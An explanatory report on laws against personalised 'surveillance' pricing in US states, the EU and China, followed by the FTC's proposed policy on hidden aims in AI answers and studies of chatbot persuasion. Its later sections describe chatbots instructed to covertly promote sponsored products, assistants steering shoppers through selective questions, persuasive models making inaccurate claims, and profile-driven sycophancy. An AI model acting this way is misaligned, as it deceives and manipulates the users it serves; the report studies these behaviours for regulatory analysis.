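A student who shows a card gets a cheaper ticket because of a personal trait, and almost nobody objects. New York's act would keep such discounts lawful if anyone who meets the published conditions can get them and the seller does not base them on individual surveillance data. New Jersey's rules for group discounts have much the same effect. Both laws treat a status that the customer volunteers differently from one that the seller infers.

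A student offered a cinema discount knows which fact the cinema is using and will show her card only if it lowers the price. She can also check that everyone with a card pays the same. A shopper whom software has classified as a new parent may not know about the label, and then she can't withhold or correct it. Consumer Reports described a customer of the supermarket chain Kroger who asked for her data under a state privacy law and received a 62-page profile. It found that Kroger's profiles included inferences about income, family size and education. Kroger denies that it uses personal data to set prices.

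The distinction works less well when refusing to share data becomes expensive. Suppose a shop charges everyone $22 for a product, then starts a loyalty scheme that requires members to share their data. Members pay $20, and the list price rises to $28. Each member has chosen to join, but a customer who keeps her data private now pays $8 more than members do and $6 more than before. If nearly everyone joins, the shop can raise the list price further with little risk of losing sales.

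Maryland's exceptions do little to prevent this. They cover any price offered through a loyalty scheme open to all consumers, any price connected with a subscription, and any price offered to someone who agrees to provide personal data in exchange. Consumer Reports points out that the loyalty exception applies even if members pay *more*. The consent exception may be even wider, since a supermarket could ask customers to accept personalised prices when they install its app, and few would read the terms. New Jersey instead requires loyalty schemes to publish their benefits and data practices, and forbids sellers from reusing data from a permitted discount for another purpose without consent.

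Consumer Reports also complains that Maryland's ban protects individuals but not narrow groups, such as people over 70 who live alone, far from a competing shop, and want a recliner. Such a group may contain only a handful of people. But the law firm DLA Piper's *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) describes the act as protecting "specific consumers or classes of consumers". Connecticut's and New Jersey's laws are clearer because their definitions expressly include groups.

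### Is purchase history different?

Businesses want legislators to treat a customer's purchase history more leniently than other data. The New Jersey Business & Industry Association asked for explicit protection for personalised offers based on past purchases, according to its *Assembly Committee Advances Fair Price Protection Act*. The idea has some appeal because a shop learns what its customers buy by selling it to them. Most people would expect a regular customer to get the occasional reward, but far fewer would expect the shop to know what they read online.

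A customer's purchases can reveal as much as any other data. Buying infant formula suggests that the customer has a baby, and suddenly switching to cheaper brands suggests that they may have lost a job. If a shop uses these clues to work out who will tolerate a higher price, it hardly matters to the customer that the shop collected the data itself.

The final New Jersey law does not appear to give past purchases the general exemption that the association wanted. Morgan Lewis includes purchase history among the personal data that sellers should check for any effect on prices or discounts. Offers based on it can still fit within a loyalty scheme, such as "buy ten jars and get one free", which gives every customer the same deal. A coupon sent only to customers who a model predicts would otherwise go to a competitor does not give everyone the same deal. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban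 on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, also lists purchase history among the data that can make a price unlawful under the city's bill. On these readings, how the seller uses purchase history matters more than the fact that the data records purchases.

### Insurance, loans and taxi fares

Insurance and credit prices have to reflect each customer's risk, so the broader laws treat them separately. Connecticut's law exempts anyone licensed under the state's insurance laws, and New York's act would also exempt insurers. Both have exceptions for credit decisions.

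To qualify for Connecticut's credit exemption, a lender must show that it relied on traditional credit data or on factors that federal lending law allows. If it charged a borrower more because her browsing history suggested she was desperate for cash, it could lose the exemption. Insurance companies get a broader exemption based on who regulates them, though their regulators have their own rules about what may affect a premium.

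Ordinary sellers can also charge for real differences in cost. In all three states, a delivery company may charge more for a longer trip, though in New Jersey the seller may not change such a price more than once in 24 hours. New York's act would let a taxi app calculate the distance or measure local demand from a location that the passenger knowingly shares, but the app could not use other personal data to estimate how badly the passenger needs the ride.

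New York City's council cited an example of the pricing it wanted to stop. A whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company said that its app charged people with low phone batteries more because they might have no other way home (Smalley). One whistleblower's account is thin evidence that this happens. But the cost exception would not cover such pricing, since it costs no more to drive someone whose phone is nearly dead.

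New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, argued in the state's announcement that grocery prices should depend on a product's cost, not on what data suggest a family might be willing to pay. Her argument goes further than the law, which restricts using personal data to charge people different prices when serving them costs the same. A shop can still charge everyone $7 for something that costs $2, even though that price also depends on what people will pay.

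### A Maryland rule that goes beyond prices

Maryland's act also prohibits the shops and delivery services covered by its price ban from using data about a protected trait to offer, advertise or sell something if this denies the customer an advantage that others receive. This applies whether the data identify the trait "directly or by implication" (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026, *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing*).

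This clause covers consumer goods and services, not just untaxed food, and it can apply even if the price is the same for everyone. For example, a supermarket could break the rule by inferring customers' religion from their purchases and leaving some of them out of a promotion. The clause concerns the effect of using the data, so a customer may not have to prove that the supermarket meant to exclude her. It comes closer than any other provision in these bans to regulating what a seller shows or recommends to each person, but it applies only to food retailers and delivery services, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

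### The retailers' case

Opponents of the bans argue that personal data help shops lower prices. They warn of fewer coupons, more wasted food and higher shelf prices. DLA Piper reports that Maryland's retailers also worry that customers will cross state lines to get personal deals. In New Jersey, NJBIA predicts that some loyalty schemes and customer-specific discounts will end.

New Jersey's law, as Morgan Lewis describes it, is aimed at prices that depend on personal data. A supermarket can reduce the price of yesterday's bread for everyone without using such data. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told the state's legislators that their bill would ban tools that help retailers cut waste, but that objection is mostly misplaced. The objection is stronger against New Jersey's separate one-year halt to new electronic shelf labels, which starts in February 2027. Shops can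 use these small screens to reduce prices quickly at the end of the day without identifying the shopper.

Almost everyone buys food, and many people can choose between several supermarkets. Rhodes and Zhou found that personalised prices tend to help buyers as a group under these conditions, so a ban on personalised grocery prices may do consumers little good on average, or even harm them.

In the same model, buyers could do worst when only some sellers had the data, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion. A national chain with millions of loyalty cards knows far more about its customers than an independent grocer does. Averages also hide the people legislators had most reason to worry about. A family with no car and one supermarket within walking distance cannot benefit much from competition, and it still has to buy food. If the supermarket works out that the family has no alternative,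 it can raise the price without losing the sale.

Public evidence of personalised grocery prices is limited, and the Instacart investigation found random price tests instead. Critics therefore also argue that the bans address a problem that doesn't exist. But if hardly any grocers personalise prices, a ban costs them little. Some independent grocers in Maryland said they did not use such tools and saw the law as protection against competitors that might. The larger cost may be to honest retailers, which have to prove that their discounts comply with a different definition in each state.

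The critics' claim that competition law already deals with any abuse is weak, since American competition law rarely helps individual shoppers.

### Could a court or Congress undo the bans?

Bans may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than disclosure requirements. In *Expressions Hair Design* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a New York law on how shops described card surcharges regulated speech. The Court contrasted it with an ordinary price rule, such as one requiring every deli to charge $10 for a sandwich. A law that limits what a seller may charge regulates conduct, even though sellers have to state their prices in words.

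Restrictions on data are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. In *Sorrell* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing and stopped drug companies from using the records to market drugs. The Court treated these limits as restrictions on speech. Data companies could make a similar argument against the part of New York's One Fair Price Act that forbids selling or sharing data to support surveillance pricing. New York could reply that it is preventing unlawful prices, whereas Vermont was targeting persuasive messages.

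Congress could also override the state laws. In March 2026 the White House urged it to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", though DLA Piper did not expect a federal pricing law soon. According to Bershteyn and colleagues, members of Congress have introduced three bills that would restrict surveillance pricing nationally, two of which would apply well beyond groceries.

### Europe's proposal for children and vulnerable buyers

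The European Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly throughout the EU, and would add new rules, including one against manipulative interfaces. Breaking any of the new rules would automatically count as unfair, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements.

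The rule on personalised prices is in Article 13. It would apply only if all of these conditions were met:

- The trader uses profiling to personalise the price.
- The way it does so is reasonably likely to cause harm.
- The trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

The American bans cover only certain goods or sellers, whereas Article 13 protects only certain buyers. It could apply to a hotel, a dating app or a shop selling thermometers, but an ordinary adult would still get only the notice that EU law already requires. Its condition about harm could also allow a cheaper price for teenagers.

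It is unclear whether a new parent would count as vulnerable. Elsewhere, the proposal describes vulnerability in terms of disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. If courts read Article 13 the same way, having a baby would probably not be enough. A parent whose baby has a high fever in the middle of the night would have a much better claim, but the shop would also have to know about the fever.

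The knowledge condition may be the bigger obstacle. If a shop's software estimates a 70% chance that a customer has recently been bereaved, the shop might argue that this falls short of reasonable certainty. Many modern pricing models produce no such estimate. They may only link browsing in a certain way at certain hours to a willingness to pay more, and the shop may never find out that many of those customers are in distress. Article 13 does not require traders to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable.

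There is a good reason not to require shops to identify every vulnerable customer, since they would have to collect exactly the kind of sensitive information that privacy law tries to keep from them. But without that duty, a trader who avoids finding out which customers are vulnerable may be legally safer than one who checks. A rule against using signs of distress to raise a price, whether or not the trader knew what they meant, would avoid this problem without requiring more data. It would be harder to enforce because someone would have to show what the pricing model had learned.

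Article 12 would forbid traders to use profiling to target advertisements at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or to use sensitive data for such targeting. Sensitive data in EU law includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The Digital Services Act already applies much of this ban to online platforms, and the proposal would extend it to other traders.

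The ban on using sensitive data could extend to some shopping records. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that a customer's order for medicines from an online pharmacy is health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. An advertiser that used such orders to find parents of sick children could therefore fall under Article 12, though one that relied on late-night searches for nursery furniture probably would not.

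The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, Article 12 contains no such ban. As proposed, Article 12 would still let an advertiser target lonely or indebted adults, as long as it used no sensitive data. The rule on manipulative interfaces might cover some of these cases.

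### When can a European refuse an automated price?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A price that software sets from a customer's profile can easily be an automated decision, but it is usually harder to establish that its effect is significant enough.

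In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities wrote that personalised prices could have a significant effect if they were so high that they effectively barred someone from certain goods or services. A home-heating quote that a family can't afford might meet that test, but an extra $8 for a thermometer seems unlikely to.

This test fits personalised pricing badly. A seller that estimates willingness to pay wants to charge the highest price the customer will accept, so a successful personalised price doesn't usually keep the customer out of the market. The parent still buys the thermometer, but loses $8. A customer whom the seller wrongly identifies as rich may have a better claim if she is offered a price she can't afford, although she has lost the chance to buy rather than any money.

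Even a significant decision can be lawful under Article 22 if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A shop would struggle to show that a personalised price was necessary for the contract, since it could have sold the thermometer at the same price to everyone. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the contract exception so that a company could rely on it even if a human could have made the decision. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision, but Article 22 does not entitle her to the price other people paid.

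The Court of Justice broadened what counts as a decision in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman who could not get a loan asked it about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

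The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in protection. The bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the final decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody has objected.

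*SCHUFA* could matter for companies that sell pricing tools. If a shop relies heavily on such a company's scores for each customer's price sensitivity, the company may itself be making an automated decision, even if an employee formally approves each price. But the case concerned a refused loan and did not lower the threshold for a significant effect, so it is more likely to help someone who gets an extortionate insurance quote than someone who overpays for a thermometer.

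A later case gives people a better chance of learning what their data changed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For a personalised price, such an explanation could come close to providing the missing baseline: "Without the inference that you have a baby, the price would have been $20." But the right depends on Article 22, so it does not cover prices whose effect is too small to count as significant.

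Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a simpler right, which is to make a company stop using their data for direct marketing, including any related profiling. This works well for someone who dislikes targeted emails, but it may work badly for someone who wants a fair price, because she could lose her personal discounts and have to pay the list price.

### China's rule on prices and messages

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, addresses unequal prices more directly. Companies that use personal information to make automated decisions must keep those decisions transparent and the results fair, and they may not treat individuals unreasonably differently in price or other terms of trade. The rule responds to a common complaint in China that travel and shopping apps charge regular customers more than new ones.

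Article 24's ban applies to every kind of buyer and product. It does not require the price to have a significant effect on the customer, so even a surcharge of a few yuan can violate it. The ban covers only unreasonable price differences, but the article does not define "unreasonable". Chinese competition guidelines from 2021 accept limited offers for new customers and random price differences that follow fair rules. But those guidelines concern dominant platforms, so a small shop cannot be sure that the same justifications will work under Article 24.

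China's 2024 consumer regulations forbid businesses from charging different prices for the same thing on the same terms *without the consumer's knowledge*. Disclosure may therefore answer a complaint under these regulations, but not necessarily one under Article 24, which has no exception for unreasonable treatment that the consumer knows about.

When a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, Article 24 gives that person the right to an explanation and the right to refuse a decision made only by automated means. This resembles the European rule, and it is similarly unclear which prices have a large enough effect to qualify.

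The article's rule on messages has no such threshold, so a person need not show that a message was harmful, that a price changed, or that she was vulnerable. A company that uses automated decisions to send people information or marketing must also offer an option that does not depend on their personal characteristics, or give them a convenient way to refuse. A shopping app that puts expensive thermometers first for new parents would have to let them see an untailored list or turn the tailoring off. It is less certain that the rule covers a chatbot's reply, because the user has asked for the information.

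## When does a hidden aim behind an AI answer deceive the user?

Suppose a thermometer costs everyone $28, and an assistant recommends it to a new parent because the assistant's operator earns a commission on it. Most American pricing laws don't apply because the price doesn't depend on the parent's data, but the general ban on deceptive practices still may. On 1 July 2026, seven weeks before its pricing proposal, the FTC published a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly design AI systems to serve goals their users would not expect. The agency was mainly worried about political bias, but its reasoning applies at least as well to commissions.

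### How the FTC gets to deception

The FTC begins with what AI companies tell the public. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing the agency cites, including Anthropic's description of its assistant Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Because companies use such language and people use these systems to solve problems, the FTC infers a promise that users will get the best answer the technology and the company's resources allow.

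According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), the FTC believes that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. If a company has designed its system to favour a goal that users have no reason to suspect, the agency thinks the company has probably misled them about something that affects their decisions. It makes no difference whether the company is promoting its own politics, avoiding bad publicity or trying to obey a state law.

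The FTC does not treat an AI model's confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, as deceptive in themselves if they result from the limits of the technology. A company could still break the law by understating how often they happen. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the agency also exempts two kinds of deliberate restriction: limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect.

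A company may also pursue another goal openly. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a notice may not be enough if it is buried in the terms of service, or if it appears only once and later marketing obscures it. The more a system's design departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. By that standard, the parent would probably need to see something like "We earn a commission on this model, and that affects what we recommend" next to the recommendation. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on adequate wording.

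### Why the FTC wrote about Colorado

The FTC wrote the statement because Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed it to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order gave the FTC 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), so the statement was almost four months late.

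The order singled out Colorado's AI law, which required companies to guard against discriminatory results. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, but the FTC says the new version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, raises many of the same concerns. As Inside Privacy (2026) explains, an AI company could be liable for discrimination caused by how its customers use its product, which gives it a reason to change the system's outputs. The FTC considers it deceptive to do so without telling users, and argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.

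Sayyed, who used to run the FTC's policy planning office, finds a flaw in this argument. The FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent deception, so a company could change its outputs to comply with Colorado's law and tell users that it had done so. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise knows of no relevant state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both that law and the FTC Act. The objection is a good one, but it only affects the claim about state laws, and a company that hides a commission can't say a state law made it do so.

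Both FTC commissioners approved the draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and invited comments until 31 July. It appears to have still been a proposal in early December. Like the pricing statement, it would not bind the courts even if finalised.

### Different prices and hidden aims

The FTC applies the same test to AI answers as to prices. It assumes that shoppers expect a uniform price and that people who ask an AI system a question expect an answer designed to help them.

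Another weakness of both arguments is that users' expectations vary and can change. A customer who opens a chatbot on a thermometer maker's website can hardly be surprised when it recommends that company's thermometers. Someone who asks a general assistant the same question has much more reason to expect impartial advice. That expectation could fade if most people knew that general assistants earned commissions. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, 56.3% of whom expected advertisements in AI answers within a year. The survey is very small, and people who expect advertisements do not necessarily expect disguised ones.

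The proposals cover different kinds of concealment. Those on pricing cover the hidden use of a person's data, so a shop that charges everyone $28 for a thermometer has nothing to disclose. Those on AI answers cover hidden aims, whether or not the answer varies between users. An assistant that recommends the thermometer to every user because of a commission may deceive all of them, while one that remembers how long a teacher's lessons are tailors its answers without deceiving anyone.

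The AI proposal therefore applies to tailoring only when it serves a hidden aim. If the assistant recommends the $28 model only to new parents, because they are the most likely to buy it and earn the operator its commission, the parents have been deceived about the aim. The proposal doesn't settle whether they also have a right to know that other people got different advice.

### Commissions and shopping agents

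The FTC (2026) referred to "ideological" objectives when it announced the proposal, but according to Inside Privacy, the draft covers "ideological or other objectives". The argument doesn't depend on the aim being political either. Commercial aims are easier to deal with in one respect, because an investigator can find evidence in a contract that someone paid for a recommendation, whereas bias in an answer about history can be a matter of opinion.

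The FTC already expects influencers to disclose when a company pays them to praise its products. The reason for disclosure applies even if the product is good, because people give less weight to praise when they know someone has paid for it. The $28 thermometer may be the best choice for a newborn, but the parent would still want to know about the commission before trusting the advice.

European law has a more specific rule. Since 2022 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required traders who show search results to disclose clearly which results are advertisements and which products rank higher because of payment. Proving a breach doesn't require evidence of what consumers expected. It is less clear whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result.

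Shopping agents can favour a product without visibly promoting it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks mainly about the features on which a sponsored product does well. It might ask a parent how much accuracy matters but not how much she wants to spend. She answers truthfully, and the part of the system that picks the product follows her answers without knowing who the sponsor is, but it still picks the sponsored $28 model. The tests were synthetic and did not involve real shoppers, so they illustrate how the bias can arise but not how often it does.

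By the FTC's reasoning, choosing the questions to benefit a sponsor would be deceptive in the same way as choosing the answer. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC considers companies liable under consumer-protection law for the actions of their AI agents, so the company could not blame the software either.

Sometimes the commercial influence comes from outside the assistant's developer. Sellers write web pages designed to make AI systems cite them, and an assistant may repeat a review whose author earns affiliate commissions. If the developer gets nothing and didn't intend this, the case looks more like an honest error than a hidden aim. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labelling an answer when it relies on sources with affiliate links or other signs of sponsorship. It also warns that too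 many labels could backfire and recommends testing them on users first.

### What the companies promise

Advertising in AI answers is recent. Google extended it to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the main companies' published policies as of May 2026. The table follows that comparison, except that the information on Google's use of the answer text comes from *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

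| Service | Where advertisements appear | How conversations affect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, labelled, for some users of the Free and Go plans | Matched to the conversation, and sometimes to past chats |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, with an explanation of the connection | Matched to the whole conversation in that session |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or, in some countries, inside the summary | Matched to the question and the generated answer |
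| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats disclosed | Chats may influence advertisements across Meta's platforms |

Perplexity, an AI search company, says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products. Anthropic has gone further and promised that Claude will carry no advertisements or unsolicited product placements, and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

Qiu and Mei found no public service that openly auctions places in the wording of an answer, although researchers have designed such auctions. Services usually keep advertisers out of the answer but let the advertising system read the conversation. A parent who mentions a fever may get an impartial answer followed by a thermometer advertisement based on what she just disclosed. A clearly labelled advertisement doesn't deceive her about the answer, but it may still raise privacy concerns or take advantage of her worry.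 US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

If a company says that advertisers do not influence its answers and they do, the FTC can bring an ordinary case about a false statement, without a new theory about what users expect.

### Do people notice?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

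Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the last column of the table gives the average share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
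| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so putting the sponsored books first in a chat had little effect on what people chose. The increase came from the instruction to persuade. Even with that instruction, only 22.3% of participants thought there had been any bias, though those who did could usually name the sponsored books.

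The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and attached warnings to the others or described them flatly. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot presented the alternatives unfavourably. The researchers did not vary the techniques separately, so they cannot be sure which one caused the choice. A regulator looking for false statements in these conversations would often find none. The FTC's focus on hidden aims is useful because an answer can mislead by what it leaves out.

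The experiment is better evidence that people miss a hidden aim than that the aim harms them. The participants were choosing a free book, and the sponsored books were no worse than the rest on average. When they were offered $1 instead of the book, people in the persuasion groups kept the book about as often as everyone else. But when the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in those groups. At least some people cared enough about the aim to change their minds, which is the kind of evidence the FTC would need to prove that the aim was material.

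Qiu and Mei review other experiments, some from 2025, that had similar results. Users often missed advertisements inserted into chatbot replies and sometimes found those replies at least as helpful as ones without advertising.

Users who suspect a bias can reduce it with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* tested ten open-source models and two OpenAI models with instructions to favour sponsored products. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, and to zero in OpenAI's. But users have to think of making the request, and most participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiments noticed nothing wrong.

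### Accurate according to whom?

Many critics of the FTC's proposal object that questions often have no single most accurate answer. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen asked three assistants to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong. Sayyed makes the same point about marriage advice.

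The FTC could reply that it doesn't need to know the right answer to object to a hidden aim. If a car company had paid for Ford's place on the list, users would want to know, however good the case for including him. But the draft partly undermines this reply by asking whether a company meant to produce a "worse output", which requires someone to judge what a better one would be. Sayyed would limit the policy to checkable facts, such as whether a system consulted the sources it claimed to. That narrower policy would clearly still cover an undisclosed commission.

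A related criticism is that no neutral model exists for a company to distort. ZwillGen argues that a model becomes accurate only because its developers make many choices about data, training and instructions. Even hallucinations depend partly on how readily developers let a model guess. In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) also reject the premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable.

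The influence of a commission can be measured fairly well. Qiu and Mei compare how likely a system is to recommend a product with and without the commercial intervention. If an assistant would recommend the $28 thermometer to 30 parents in 100 without the commission and to 70 with it, the commission accounts for 40 of the recommendations. The baseline is the system without the commission, which need not be neutral or even very good. This method works well if the company can delete an instruction and run the test again, but it is much harder to use if the aim has shaped months of training.

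Critics also fear that the policy will discourage companies from making their models safer or fairer. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of wrongly treating any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. ZwillGen cites facial recognition as an example. Early systems worked well for white men and badly for many other people, and correcting that bias made the systems more accurate.

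The FTC accepts that AI systems usually have several objectives, exempts some safety measures, and lets companies disclose the rest. A correction that makes answers more accurate also shouldn't count as steering them away from accuracy. But Sayyed complains that the agency's examples all concern left-wing aims, while it exempts safety refusals without explaining why users would expect them. So a company can't easily tell which of its choices it has to disclose.

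The distinction between errors and design choices could also give companies a bad incentive. Suppose a model has learned from its training data to recommend lower salaries to women, as in Born and colleagues' study. The developer can call that gap a limitation of the technology, but correcting it would be a deliberate choice that somebody might call ideological. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving the gap alone, even though the corrected model would serve women better.

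The FTC's evidence is thin too. Sayyed points out that the law usually treats slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as too vague to mislead anyone. The 90% figure suggests that people rely on AI answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the aims behind them. The agency bases its claim that developers secretly distort facts on one news report about an employee's remarks. User surveys and orders requiring companies to hand over information could fill some of these gaps.

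Companies would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects their decisions about what a model says. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of AI models. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the Constitution does not protect. That answer is stronger when a company conceals a commission than when its model has a political slant.

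### When the company admits its aim

In their experiments, Salvi and colleagues warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". This is close to the clear, persistent notice that the FTC wants. Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who had no warning, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may have read the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

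Some of those people may simply have liked the book. That would be harder to say about a parent who asks for help at three in the morning and reads, "We earn a commission on the $28 thermometer and will encourage you to buy it." Suppose the assistant then describes babies whose parents noticed a fever too late. If the stories are true, the FTC would struggle to call the conversation deceptive, because the parent knows the facts and the aim. The FTC would have to argue unfairness instead, and the company would reply that a parent who had read the notice could easily have ignored the advice.

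## How much does tailoring add to an AI system's influence?

A frightening story about a missed fever would unsettle most parents, even if the assistant telling it knew nothing about them. To measure what tailoring adds, researchers have to compare the same assistant with and without a profile of the user. Many experiments instead compare an AI system with a human persuader, an advertisement or an unrelated chat. Those comparisons measure how persuasive the system is, but not how much of its influence comes from knowing the user.

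The best evidence so far suggests that when an AI system argues about politics, having a profile of the user adds little to its influence. Profiles more clearly increase sycophancy, making many models more likely to agree with users who are wrong.

### Persuasion without a profile

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

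The researchers had told the models to supply plenty of information, which seems to explain most of their advantage. The AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The advantage extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

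In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

### What a profile adds

The largest direct test of personalisation is older. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. They tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

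- They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with the participants' opinions, demographic details and politics.
- They generated several candidate replies and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade that particular person.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Other changes to the system had larger effects.

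| Change to the system | Extra movement in opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Personalisation | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open-source models) | 2.32 points |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 points |

Several of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model and method that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

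The number of claims seems to have persuaded people, rather than the false claims in particular. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to make many claims may run out of accurate ones.

Listeners are unlikely to correct for this. In the later study with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. A parent who gets twenty confidently stated claims about thermometers may find them convincing even if six are wrong.

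### Why another study seemed to disagree

A well-known experiment appears to show that personal data has a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans held ten-minute online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

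When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. Without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Human debaters got no measurable benefit from the same details, although they had little time to use them.

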